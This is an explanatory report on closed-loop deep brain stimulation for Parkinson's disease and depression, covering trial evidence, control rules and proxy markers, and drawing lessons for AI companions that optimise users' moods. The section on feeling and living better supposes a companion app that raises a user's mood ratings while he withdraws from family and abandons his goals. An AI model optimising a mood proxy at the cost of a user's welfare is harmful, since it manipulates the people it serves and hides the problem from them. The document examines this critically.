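# What closed-loop brain stimulation teaches about AI systems that regulate users' moods

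## Brain stimulation, feedback loops and mood-regulating AI

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes in a chosen region deep in the brain, and an implanted stimulator sends electrical pulses through them. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Some newer implants also record brain activity near the electrodes and adjust their pulses in response, and researchers are testing such implants in people with severe depression. Developers have also built conversational AI products that change their replies according to how the user seems to feel. Both technologies run a feedback loop in which the system measures something about the person's state, acts to change that state, and measures again.

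### What DBS treats

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved DBS for five conditions: Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, epilepsy, dystonia (a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions) and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) (Johnson, Provenza and colleagues, 2026, *Deep brain stimulation clinical trials*). Medtronic (2025), one of the main manufacturers, says more than 185,000 people have received its DBS therapy since 1987.

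OCD is the only psychiatric condition of the five, and the stimulator's approval for it is weaker. Medtronic sells the stimulator for OCD as a humanitarian device, a US category for small patient groups that does not require proof of effectiveness. Medtronic's *Important Safety Information* states that effectiveness for this use "has not been demonstrated", and restricts it to adults with severe OCD for whom at least three antidepressants of one class have failed. It also warns that the surgery has risks, including bleeding in the brain, stroke and infection, that are sometimes fatal, and that stimulation may cause new psychiatric symptoms or worsen existing ones.

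No regulator appears to have approved DBS for depression. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) reported in July 2025 that none had. But in July 2005 the FDA approved another implant for chronic or recurrent depression, a vagus nerve stimulator, which acts on the brain indirectly through a nerve in the neck. The device had been approved in Europe and Canada since 2001, according to FDAnews' *FDA Approves Cyberonics' VNS Device for Treatment of Adult Depression* (2005). In November 2026 an industry insider wrongly told Zou Zhenjie (2026), of the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that no implant of any kind had been approved for depression.

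How well the vagus nerve device works remained uncertain after its approval. Psychiatric News' *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Device Approved With Multiple Cautions* reported that in one early trial, 15 percent of patients had responded by the end of the 12-week acute phase and 27 percent at one year. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, still wants better evidence. Its *Vagus Nerve Stimulation (VNS) for Treatment Resistant Depression (TRD)* describes a 2019 decision under which it pays for the device within approved placebo-controlled trials and their follow-up studies.

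DBS has had mixed results in depression. Early studies reported encouraging response rates, though in some of them everyone knew the stimulation was on. Two large controlled trials then stopped early because interim analyses found no significant difference between active stimulation and control (*Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*). Figee and colleagues, all three of whom report financial ties to device makers, put more weight on long-term follow-up, where a meta-analysis counted half of 275 patients as responders. They think the benefit builds slowly, so a trial has to run long enough to detect it. A new US trial, TRANSCEND, accordingly measures improvement over a year of active or sham stimulation.

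Even less evidence supports closed-loop treatment of depression, which began with a single patient. A team at Zhejiang University in China announced in November 2026 that all six patients with its self-adjusting implant had responded and five had gone into remission. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) points out that the study had no control group and that the team has published no paper. The company behind the device plans registration trials for 2027.

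### The parts of a loop

In conventional deep brain stimulation (DBS), a clinician chooses the settings and the stimulator delivers them whatever the brain is doing at the time. Engineers call this open-loop stimulation. It works like a heater without a thermostat, which gives out the same heat on a mild day as on a freezing one. Closed-loop (or adaptive) stimulation responds to a signal from the patient's body, much as a thermostat responds to the temperature of a room. In February 2025, Medtronic won FDA approval for an adaptive DBS system for Parkinson's disease, which the company describes as the world's first.

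Closed-loop stimulation is attractive because symptoms vary over a day and fixed settings do not. Kachhadia, Sibhai and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation*, connect this mismatch to speech problems, mood changes and unwanted muscle contractions, and note that constant stimulation also drains the battery. They also note that decades of large randomized trials support open-loop DBS, while most closed-loop studies have been small and short, and often unblinded.

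Closed-loop control is much older than adaptive DBS. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers insulin pumps that respond to blood glucose and ventilators that respond to blood oxygen. It defines all such devices as having sensors, a control algorithm, and actuators that deliver or remove energy or a substance. For loops that act on mood, it helps to name two more parts, the target and the person.

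| Part of the loop | Room thermostat | Adaptive implant for Parkinson's disease | AI system that responds to mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Air temperature at the sensor | Strength of a brain rhythm near the electrode | The user's words, voice, ratings or heart rate |
| Target | 20 °C | A range for the strength of that rhythm | A calmer or more cheerful reading |
| Control rule | Heat on below 19 °C, off above 21 °C | More stimulation above the range, less below it | A trained model that ranks replies by their likely effect |
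| Action | Heat | Electrical pulses | The next message or suggestion |
| What changes in response | The room | The patient | The user |

The signal in such a loop is a marker, a measurable quantity that stands in for the person's condition. In Parkinson's disease the usual marker is the power of the beta rhythm, brain activity at 13 to 30 cycles a second, which tends to be high when movement symptoms are bad. The control rule can be a single threshold or adjust the stimulation continuously as the marker moves away from its target. Lu and Miao (2026), in *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, put the delay between measurement and response at roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds in adaptive systems for Parkinson's.

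Even open-loop DBS has a feedback loop, a slow one that runs through a clinician. According to *Advances in closed-loop deep brain stimulation devices*, a neurologist changes the settings every 3 to 12 months, after hearing how the patient has been doing. Moving the adjustment into the device makes it many millions of times faster. But the device responds only to the beta rhythm its electrode picks up, while a neurologist may learn in conversation that the tremor is gone and the patient's marriage is in trouble.

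If a candle is burning under a thermostat, the sensor may read 20 degrees and keep the heating off while the room gets cold, even though every component is working as designed. Implants can make the same kind of error. Kachhadia and colleagues warn that a patient's marker can fluctuate over time, shift as the disease progresses or pick up interference from movement. The device may then stimulate at the wrong moment or fail to stimulate when the patient needs it.

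Patients also differ from rooms. In *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, observes that when the controlled variable is physiological, the patient becomes part of the control system, and clinicians may do less of the responding themselves. A patient's brain and habits can change under treatment, so the relation between marker and condition may be different in the twelfth month than in the first. Patients also have views about where the target should be. The FDA guidance lists some hazards of automation itself, including flaws in the algorithm and "automation bias", the tendency of users to believe an automated system's information without checking it. It adds that implanted neurostimulators may raise further issues outside its scope, for example from long-term use.

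### How clinicians score depression

No blood test or scan gives a standard measure of how depressed someone is, so trials rely on interviews. Most use the Hamilton scale, the Montgomery–Åsberg scale or both. The common 17-item version of the Hamilton scale runs from 0 to 52, and the Montgomery–Åsberg scale runs from 0 to 60. Higher scores on both mean more severe symptoms.

In *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia*, a psychiatrist spent 15 to 30 minutes on each Hamilton interview, asking about 14 of the items and rating the other three by observing the patient. The items cover the past week and include mood, sleep, weight loss and thoughts of suicide. A psychotherapy trial, *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping in Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy vs. Short-Term Psychodynamic Psychotherapy for Adult Depression*, gives the example of guilt,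 which scores 0 if absent, 1 for self-reproach, 2 for brooding over past errors, 3 for delusions of guilt and 4 for hearing accusing voices. The trial also cites a review that found high correlations between raters, from 0.82 to 0.98. But raters rely largely on what the patient tells them, so someone who conceals suicidal thoughts or has trouble putting feelings into words (alexithymia) can get a score that is consistent across raters and still misleading.

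Trials then use the scores to count responses and remissions. "Response" usually means a fall of at least half from the patient's starting score. "Remission" means a score below a fixed cutoff, which *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* sets at 8 on the Hamilton scale. A responder can still be far from remission. A patient who falls from 30 to 15 has responded, yet the psychotherapy trial, which counted anyone at 14 or above as at least moderately depressed, would have admitted that patient as a new case. Remission cutoffs also vary between studies. *WISE-Therapy (What's Important: Schedule and Engage) and bouldering psychotherapy for depression* notes that researchers have set remission on the Montgomery–Åsberg scale anywhere from 12 or less to 7 or less, so a patient with a score of 10 is in remission in one paper and not in another.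 Inside BCI reports that the Zhejiang team has not disclosed which scale it used to count its six responses and five remissions. Without that information, the figures are hard to compare with anyone else's.

In ordinary drug treatment, at least, these scores are a fairly good guide to a patient's quality of life. *The relation between observer-rated depressive symptoms and patient-rated quality of life* pooled trials of the antidepressant mirtazapine and found strong agreement after six weeks between clinicians' Hamilton scores and patients' ratings of quality of life. But the trials were short and had no placebo groups, and industry paid for all of them. Researchers interested in quality of life and daily functioning still tend to measure them with separate questionnaires, as the study with the remission cutoff of 8 did.

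Closed-loop treatment also needs a faster measure of mood. A Hamilton interview sums up a week, while an implant may act several times a second. The device therefore has to run on a marker that researchers have matched to the slower interview scores or to the patient's brief mood ratings. This makes the marker an indirect measure of the illness, because the scores it is matched to are themselves indirect.

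### Feeling better and living better

An AI companion is a conversational AI product that its maker offers for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companions belong to a broader class, affect-optimizing systems, which choose their actions by the measured or predicted effect on a user's emotional or bodily state. ("Affect" is a person's momentary feeling, which psychologists usually describe by its pleasantness and level of arousal.) A chatbot belongs to this class if, for example, its developer trains it on users' reactions, or if it uses heart rate data from a watch to pick the reply most likely to lower the user's heart rate. A friendly tone alone is not enough. People enter such a loop by installing an app, without surgery and often without a clinician who sees them every few months to ask how they have been.

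Affect differs from welfare, which is how well a person's life is going for that person. Someone in mourning feels terrible but may be doing what they need to do. The opposite case, in which mood improves but welfare may not, matters more for mood-regulating AI. For example, a man who talks to a companion app every evening might see his average mood rating rise from 4 to 7 out of 10 over three months, while he stops returning his sister's calls and drops the training course he had been saving for.

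Philosophers commonly sort theories of welfare into three families, a division Derek Parfit made standard in the 1980s. These families have different implications for this man's welfare.

- **Hedonism** holds that welfare consists in pleasant experience minus unpleasant experience. So far, then, he is better off. But a hedonist adds up a whole life, and if the isolation makes the next ten years lonelier, the three good months may have been a bad bargain.
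- **Desire-based theories** hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. He wanted the qualification, so he has lost something however he feels. The difficult version of the case is the one in which the evening conversations have also worn away the wish. A simple desire theory then has little left to object to, and for this reason many of its defenders count only the desires a person would have if well informed and thinking clearly.
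- **Objective-list theories** hold that some things, typically friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Pleasure is usually on the list too, so he has gained in one respect. He has lost in at least two others, and on most versions of the list he is worse off.

All three views can imply that the app has failed him, but they require different evidence. A hedonist needs a long follow-up. A desire theorist needs to know what he wanted before the loop began, so someone has to ask him at the start. On an objective-list view, an observer would look at his friendships and his work and give his mood ratings only part of the weight. A mood score that rises over twelve weeks, which is about what a product team or a short trial would have, is not enough to settle the question on any of these views.

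A system of this kind therefore uses a marker as a proxy for symptoms or mood, and symptoms or mood as a proxy for how the person's life is going. In the room with the candle, the owner feels the cold and checks the thermostat. A person inside a mood loop may be slower to notice a problem, because the system reduces the discomfort that would prompt them to look. Implants and AI systems both raise the question of when a system that succeeds on its marker fails the person, and who could tell.

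## How an adaptive implant decides when to stimulate: the case of Parkinson's disease

Medtronic had been selling its adaptive system in Japan since 2020 when the FDA approved it in February 2025, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025). Suitable implants already contained the software, switched off, so patients who had one did not need new hardware. Citeline's *Medtronic Widens Parkinson's aDBS Opportunity With Key US Approvals* put the number of such patients at more than 40,000 worldwide. Parkinson's remains the only condition for which the FDA has approved adaptive DBS, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*.

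### What the implant measures

People with Parkinson's disease have too little dopamine, and most take levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine. When a dose wears off, they become slow and stiff, which doctors call being "off". They are "on" while the drug is working, but it can also cause dyskinesia (involuntary writhing or jerking), and too much stimulation can make this worse.

Surgeons often place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure involved in movement. The beta rhythm there weakens as levodopa or effective DBS improves movement, so the implant can use the rhythm's strength, called beta power, as a running indication of how slow and stiff the patient is. The implant can record the rhythm through the same lead that delivers the pulses.

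However, beta activity explains only about 17 to 20 percent of the variation in symptom severity between patients, according to a review by Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. They add that the loop relies on moment-to-moment changes within one patient, which comparisons between patients do not capture. Beta power is a poor guide to tremor, and its relation to mood is weak and inconsistent.

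*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how Medtronic's device computes the marker. The electrode picks up the local field potential, the summed electrical activity of nearby nerve cells, and the device samples it 250 times a second. A Fourier transform splits the signal into its component frequencies. The device adds up the power in a 5 Hz band around the patient's own peak, and in its faster mode averages the result every 100 milliseconds. For a patient whose peak is at 16.6 Hz, the band runs from about 14 to 19 Hz. Clinicians may choose a peak anywhere from 8 to 30 Hz, so the "beta" marker sometimes lies in the slower alpha range.

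Some patients have no usable peak. Clinicians found a usable peak in 85 percent of the patients they checked while they were on medication and 92 percent of those they checked while they were off it. These figures may be too high, because some doctors had screened patients for a peak before enrolling them.

### The two control rules

Let P be beta power and A the current amplitude of the pulses, in milliamps (mA). The clinician sets a lower limit, Amin, and an upper limit, Amax, which is the stimulation cap. The single-threshold rule has one threshold, T:

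- If P > T, A rises to Amax.
- If P < T, A falls to Amin.

Each change begins once P has stayed past the threshold for a fraction of a second, and takes about a quarter of a second to complete. Engineers designed this rule to cut short the long bursts of beta activity that accompany symptoms.

The dual-threshold rule has an upper threshold, U, and a lower one, L. It moves the amplitude in small steps, u upwards and d downwards:

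- If P > U, the new A = min(A + u, Amax).
- If L ≤ P ≤ U, A stays the same.
- If P < L, the new A = max(A − d, Amin).

This rule works over minutes, to follow the slower rise and fall of beta power as medication wears off and takes effect. In the invented example below, L is 100 and U is 200 (in arbitrary units), and the amplitude starts at 2.1 mA, with limits of 2.0 and 2.5 mA. It can rise by 0.2 mA a minute and fall by 0.1 mA a minute, so going from the lower limit to the upper takes 2.5 minutes and going back takes 5. These were the default times in Medtronic's main trial.

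| Minute | Beta power | Position | New amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | Within the range | 2.1 mA |
| 2 | 240 | Above it | 2.3 mA |
| 3 | 230 | Above it | 2.5 mA |
| 4 | 220 | Above it | 2.5 mA (at the cap) |
| 5 | 160 | Within the range | 2.5 mA |
| 6 | 90 | Below it | 2.4 mA |
| 7 | 80 | Below it | 2.3 mA |

In minute 4 beta power is still too high, but the cap prevents any further increase in amplitude. In minute 5 beta power is back in range, and the amplitude stays at the maximum. Under a single-threshold rule with T at 170, the same readings would have produced an amplitude of 2.0 mA in minute 1, 2.5 mA in minutes 2 to 4, and 2.0 mA again from minute 5.

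Clinicians set the limits by examining the patient. In the trial, Amax was the highest safe amplitude that controlled symptoms with minimal side effects when the patient was off medication, and Amin was the lowest that still controlled them when the patient was on medication. Some earlier studies let the amplitude fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned.

For the dual-threshold rule, the clinician then measured beta power for 30 seconds at each limit while the patient was off medication. The reading at Amin became the upper threshold and the reading at Amax became the lower one. The target is therefore the patient's own range of beta power between the least and the most stimulation that the clinician finds acceptable, rather than a "healthy" level taken from people without the disease.

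### What ADAPT-PD found

Medtronic's main trial, ADAPT-PD, tested both rules at home in patients from ten centres in North America and Europe. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial's primary cohort of 68 people, who were already doing well on continuous DBS. They spent about a month on their usual settings, followed by up to two months while the adaptive modes were set up. Those who tolerated both modes then spent 30 days on each, in random order, and those who tolerated one were assessed on only that one. Afterwards, participants could stay on an adaptive mode for about ten more months.

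Fifteen participants left during enrolment, most because they failed screening. The trial also excluded people with more than one stimulator and people who scored above 25 on a common depression questionnaire, so it provides little evidence about patients with serious depression. Bronte-Stewart's conference abstract, *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement*, reports that at least one adaptive mode was feasible for 45 of 52 participants and that 30 tolerated both. The main results therefore cover about two-thirds of the people who enrolled.

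The trial's main outcome was "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia, measured from patients' diaries. For at least three days, participants recorded every half hour whether they were "on", "off" or asleep, and whether they had troublesome dyskinesia. An implant that kept beta power perfectly in range would still have failed if the diaries had shown too little "on" time without troublesome dyskinesia.

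The standard for success was low, however. A mode passed if at least half of its participants lost less than two hours of good "on" time a day compared with continuous stimulation, so someone who lost an hour and fifty minutes every day would have counted as a success. By this measure, 91 percent of participants succeeded in dual-threshold mode and 79 percent in single-threshold mode. The investigators adopted the two-hour margin after the fact, replacing a looser one. The FDA considered the new margin more conservative but noted that the change ruled out formal confirmatory statistics. The conference abstract gives higher success rates, 95 and 92 percent, probably because it used the original margin.

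On average, participants gained 1.4 hours of good "on" time a day in dual-threshold mode and 0.6 hours in single-threshold mode, but results varied widely between patients. Koeglsperger and colleagues count 22 patients who did better in dual-threshold mode than on continuous stimulation and 13 who did worse. In single-threshold mode, 13 did better and 16 did worse. The reviewers place the average gain near the smallest that patients would find meaningful, and note that starting DBS or a similar device therapy typically adds three to five hours. Quality-of-life scores did not change.

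The comparison with continuous stimulation was also unblinded. Participants did not know which adaptive mode they were in, but they knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation. The continuous period always came first. Medtronic acknowledges the lack of blinding in *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025). Patients who expect a new treatment to help may record more good hours, so expectation could account for some of the gain.

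Reports conflict on which mode of stimulation clinicians' ratings of movement favour. Koeglsperger and colleagues say the ratings modestly favoured dual-threshold mode, but Dagostini, Rech and Fruett (2026), in *Effectiveness of Adaptive/Closed-loop Deep Brain Stimulation Compared to Conventional Deep Brain Stimulation*, found that motor scores in ADAPT-PD modestly favoured continuous stimulation. Their pooled analysis of randomized trials showed no significant difference. Their report is weak evidence either way, because it is only an abstract and its trial counts are inconsistent, with four stated in one sentence and six implied in another.

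Single-threshold mode delivered 15 percent less electrical energy than continuous stimulation, but the battery may not last longer because, according to Koeglsperger and colleagues, sensing can raise power use by up to about 15 percent. The safety results were reassuring, at least for people who tolerated the set-up. All but one of the stimulation-related side effects resolved during set-up and adjustment, and the trial recorded no serious device-related events through long-term follow-up.

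Of the 45 participants, 44 chose to stay on adaptive stimulation for the long term, 27 in dual-threshold mode and 17 in single-threshold mode. Around 45 percent of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed less good "on" time than before. Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that these patients may have valued steadier symptoms, fewer side effects at certain times of day or a greater sense of control. They may also have been attached to the newer treatment. The diary reflects what patients care about more closely than beta power does, but it evidently doesn't capture all of it.

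### Smaller studies and trials under way

Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, programmed the commercial dual-threshold system in eight patients. Seven completed the programming and rated themselves at home several times a day. Their average rating of overall well-being rose from 5.9 to 6.7, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the seven. Six stayed on adaptive mode. The patients in this study also knew which treatment they were getting. Set-up took about eight visits on average, and the patient who dropped out found the visits too burdensome for the expected benefit.

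*At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a blinded case in which a man received four weeks of adaptive stimulation and then four weeks of continuous stimulation. He took a finger-tapping test on most days and scored slightly better in the adaptive weeks, 81 against 76. But his daytime beta power was higher in those weeks, probably because the implant was delivering less stimulation on average. Judged by beta power alone, he did worse on adaptive stimulation. A single patient who tried the modes in a single order cannot show which is better, but the case does show that comparing them by beta power can give a different result from comparing them by movement.

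*Beta burst-driven adaptive deep brain stimulation for gait impairment and freezing* reports a double-blind study of seven patients. Compared with no stimulation, adaptive stimulation reduced freezing, in which patients suddenly cannot step forward. It worked about as well as continuous stimulation.

Larger trials are now testing whether adaptive stimulation is better than continuous stimulation. Clinical Trials Finder's *Adaptive vs. Continuous Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* lists CLOSE-PD, a Dutch randomized trial of 130 people with a start date in January 2026. It will test whether adaptive stimulation produces a greater gain in good "on" time over six months, which is a harder test than the one in ADAPT-PD. A registry entry on Syfrah describes a crossover trial of another system, AlphaDBS. That trial is double-blind, which would address the risk that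 expectations affect the results.

### How the trigger fails

A threshold rule responds to anything that raises the reading in its frequency band, whether or not the disease is the cause. The heart's electrical activity and interference from movement can both leak into the recording. Stanslaski and colleagues report that six of the 68 participants in ADAPT-PD had no usable signal because of such artefacts. The device averages its readings and waits before acting on them, but Koeglsperger and colleagues consider these protections insufficient against movement and outside interference. In a patient with two stimulators, one implant may also respond to the other's pulses, so under the FDA-approved labelling, clinicians should not use adaptive mode in these patients.

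Movement artefacts can also make the implant stimulate too much. In one patient treated by Busch and colleagues, walking raised the beta reading mainly through artefact, and the implant increased stimulation in response. The clinicians took the signal from the other side of the brain, lowered the cap on stimulation and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before reacting. Dyskinesia can also raise the reading, and the extra stimulation that follows makes the involuntary movements worse.

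Beta power also falls during sleep, so the implant reduces stimulation at night, and it may fail to increase it again in the morning if the upper threshold is too high. Busch and colleagues had to correct long morning "off" periods, among other problems, after the first set-up. In three of the 16 brain hemispheres they treated, beta power also drifted over several days, so thresholds that had worked could stop working. Surgery can suppress beta power for weeks, so Koeglsperger and colleagues advise waiting at least a month before switching on adaptive mode.

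Badly set thresholds can stop the loop from adapting. At the first follow-up visit, stimulation was stuck at its upper or lower limit in six of the 16 hemispheres, which made it in effect open-loop again. For one patient, the team had set the thresholds from a short recording in the clinic, and they were too high for daily life, so stimulation stayed at its minimum while the patient still had "off" symptoms.

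A well-tuned loop can still miss symptoms that beta power does not track. In *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease*, one of four patients went back to continuous stimulation because it suppressed tremor better. The tremor had reappeared when the adaptive amplitude fell towards its lower limit. A patient in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* was satisfied with beta-based stimulation overall but still had trouble walking. The FDA's list of possible side effects of DBS also includes euphoria and disinhibition, which neither beta power nor a movement diary measures.

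Patients can usually notice a tremor or a frozen step themselves, and a doctor can see it. A patient who thinks the adaptive mode is working badly can pause it, and the implant then returns to a fixed level of stimulation that the clinician has chosen.

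## Closed-loop treatment of depression and the signals it relies on

Doctors already use closed-loop stimulation for epilepsy and movement disorders, but *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists depression and OCD among the conditions for which it is still in trials. Depression has no tremor for a doctor to watch and no marker as well established as the beta rhythm in Parkinson's disease. The first team to build a closed loop for depression therefore had to begin by searching for a marker in one patient's brain.

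That team, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), turned to closed-loop stimulation partly because of the failures of fixed stimulation. Krystal, Chang and colleagues summarise the two large controlled trials in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. In one, 20 percent of patients responded to active stimulation and 14 percent to sham; in the other, 20 percent and 17 percent did. Each trial stimulated the same site in every patient, around the clock. The benefits of DBS also usually appear too slowly to guide dosing.

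Krystal and colleagues also ask what stimulation does to a patient who has no symptoms at the time. It may do harm. In *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026) describe preliminary results from Michael Fox's group on stimulation sites connected to the brain's depression circuit. Stimulating these sites was associated with improvement in people who had been severely depressed, and with new depression in people who had not been depressed. If these results hold up, stimulating only when symptoms are present could avoid this harm as well as save battery power.

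### The first patient

*Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) describes the treatment of a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression began in childhood. Electroconvulsive therapy and several combinations of antidepressants had failed.

In October 2019, surgeons placed ten thin electrodes in emotion-related regions on both sides of her brain, including the amygdala, the hippocampus and the ventral striatum (part of the reward circuitry). During the ten days the electrodes stayed in, the team recorded her brain activity continuously, tried stimulating different sites and had her fill in 335 rating scales for depression and anxiety. Her ratings fell into two clusters, which the team treated as a high-symptom state and a low-symptom state.

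The researchers then trained classifiers on 35 stretches of resting brain activity, each 15 minutes long, to identify whether each came from a high-symptom or low-symptom state. A classifier could do this using only the power of the gamma rhythm, fast activity above roughly 30 cycles a second, in the amygdala. Higher gamma power accompanied worse symptoms. The classifier was right 77 percent of the time, or for about 27 of the 35 stretches. Its AUC was 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen high-symptom stretch would score higher than a randomly chosen low-symptom one 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

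The team also needed a site where stimulation improved her symptoms. At the best contacts in the right ventral striatum, it did so in 11 of 13 trials. There was less evidence that stimulation there also lowered the marker. Only five trials had both symptom ratings and recordings, and gamma power fell in the two in which she felt better but not in the other three.

After removing the temporary electrodes, surgeons implanted a NeuroPace stimulator, which the FDA has approved for epilepsy. One lead in the right amygdala detected the marker, and another in the right ventral striatum delivered the pulses. The marker still tracked her symptoms in recordings from the new device, with amygdala gamma power explaining 68 percent of the variation in her score on a six-item version of the Hamilton scale across 16 ratings.

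The control rule had a single threshold, like the simpler of the two rules for Parkinson's disease. Whenever gamma power crossed it, the device gave a six-second burst at 1 mA, which was too weak for her to feel. The team had also tried 2 mA, but she noticed it, and in some trials her symptoms responded less well than at 1 mA.

The morning after the team switched on the loop, her six-item Hamilton score had fallen from 12 to 1. Her Montgomery–Åsberg score fell from 33 to 14 within 12 days, which counts as a response, and below 10 several months later, which counts as remission.

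### What the cap did

Over two months, the device detected the marker an average of 468 times a day. The team capped stimulation at 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes in total, so that evening stimulation would not disturb her sleep. On an average day, then, the cap determined the dose, and more than a third of the detections triggered no stimulation.

The daily count varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 206. The table shows what the rule would deliver on an average day and on days one standard deviation above and below average.

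| Day | Detections | Bursts delivered | Total stimulation | Detections with no burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 262 | 262 | 26 minutes | 0 |
| Average | 468 | 300 | 30 minutes | 168 |
| Busy | 674 | 300 | 30 minutes | 374 |

The busy day has more than two and a half times as many detections as the quiet one but only about 15 percent more stimulation. If the counts followed a bell curve, she would have reached the cap on about four days in five.

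The cap also affected when she received treatment. If she woke at 7 a.m. and detections were spread evenly over 16 waking hours, the device would have used up its 300 bursts by about 5.15 p.m. on an average day and by shortly after 2 p.m. on a busy one. Scangos and colleagues found that the number of detections each day rose and fell with her depression ratings, so treatment would probably have stopped earliest on her worse days.

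None of this seems to have hurt her, since she went into remission. Perhaps she did not need every burst that the marker called for. But it makes her case weak evidence for closed-loop control itself. A timer that spread 300 bursts over the day would have delivered nearly the same dose on most days, and nobody knows whether she would have done worse on it.

The study has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It had only one patient, and although she did not know where or at what settings the team was stimulating, the clinicians sometimes did, which may have affected her response. The device could detect only a few kinds of signal, in windows of a few seconds. The researchers also left open how far the marker might drift over time. They note that only about 3.5 percent of patients like her go into remission within a year under usual treatment, so a spontaneous recovery on the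 night the device came on would be very unlikely. It is harder to rule out that she improved because she expected to.

### Trials that switch the loop off

Her treatment was part of a trial called PReSiDio, which expects 12 participants. UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression* describes the same sequence of mapping like her ten-day one, a second operation and a search for a personal marker, which takes about 4 to 12 months. Each participant then spends a year in a test phase that includes two six-week periods without stimulation. A summary on Power, a website that lists clinical trials, mentions a further comparison that the first case lacked, in which a sham marker triggers the stimulation. Participants in that condition still get bursts, but at moments unrelated to their symptoms.

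The second UCSF trial is for people with bipolar II disorder, who have episodes of depression and of hypomania, an abnormally elevated, energetic or irritable state that is milder than mania. UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression* sets out three 12-week periods for each of ten participants, in varying order:

- closed-loop stimulation
- intermittent stimulation on a fixed schedule
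- sham stimulation

The first period begins after a random delay of zero, two or four weeks, during which participants stay on closed-loop stimulation. The random delay makes it harder for them and the clinicians who rate them to guess when something has changed. Participants must keep taking medication against mania throughout, unless there is a safety reason to stop.

Comparing the closed-loop and sham periods will test whether the treatment works. Comparing closed-loop with fixed intermittent stimulation will test whether responding to a marker adds any benefit, as long as both deliver similar amounts of stimulation. If most participants reach a daily cap, as the first patient probably did, the two active treatments will be nearly identical, and finding no difference between them will be weak evidence about whether markers help. Even without that problem, trials with ten or twelve participants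 could detect only large differences.

PReSiDio also requires that a candidate's six-item Hamilton score vary by at least two points when measured three times a day for three days, because the team cannot find a marker for a state that never changes. This excludes people whose depression is severe but steady, so the results may not apply to them.

UCSF has released only interim findings so far. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* reports that in each of the first four participants, stimulating at least one site reliably produced an immediate improvement, and the results indicated that intermittent, marker-triggered stimulation could sustain the benefit. The slides by Krystal and colleagues list six participants and describe the evidence that closed-loop DBS may be a viable treatment as preliminary. UCSF does not appear to have published a comparison of periods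 with and without stimulation, and both trials are still accepting patients.

### DeepAxtiv

Zhejiang University's system, DeepAxtiv, works similarly. According to Jiang Yun (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, its iTarget component picks a stimulation site for each patient, iSense turns depressive symptoms into a measurable brain signal, and iAdapt adjusts the stimulation in response to brain feedback. The team says its six patients began to improve within one to eight weeks.

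One of the researchers, Yang Yuxiao, described a single case at a forum in November 2026, and Inside BCI summarises the talk. The patient was a 30-year-old woman who had been depressed for about eight years. Surgeons first placed temporary electrodes covering nine regions on each side of her brain, and implanted the long-term stimulator about two months later. She improved within a week and stayed fairly stable for more than 40 weeks. When the team switched the stimulation off, her symptoms changed markedly, and they eased once it was on again. Inside BCI considers this the strongest evidence so far, though it comes from one patient and there is no report of blinding. It suggests that the stimulation helped her, but doesn't test whether the closed-loop adjustment contributed.

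The team compares its results with an international average for DBS of 54 percent response and 41 percent remission, usually after one to two years. If the true response rate were 54 percent, all six patients would respond only about 2.5 percent of the time. But 54 percent may be too low a benchmark. Fleeting and colleagues report that targeting based on a map of each patient's nerve fibres has raised long-term response rates at one DBS site from about 50 to about 80 percent. At 80 percent, all six would respond about a quarter of the time.

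An American trial supports the same point, using ordinary continuous stimulation with no automatic adjustment. In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023) report that nine of their ten patients had responded after 24 weeks and seven were in remission. So careful choice of the target could explain much of what the Zhejiang team saw, including the speed. Zhang Hongjian, a researcher at the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology, told Zou that the team should establish separately what target selection, symptom sensing and automatic adjustment each contribute. I would put that ahead of enrolling more patients.

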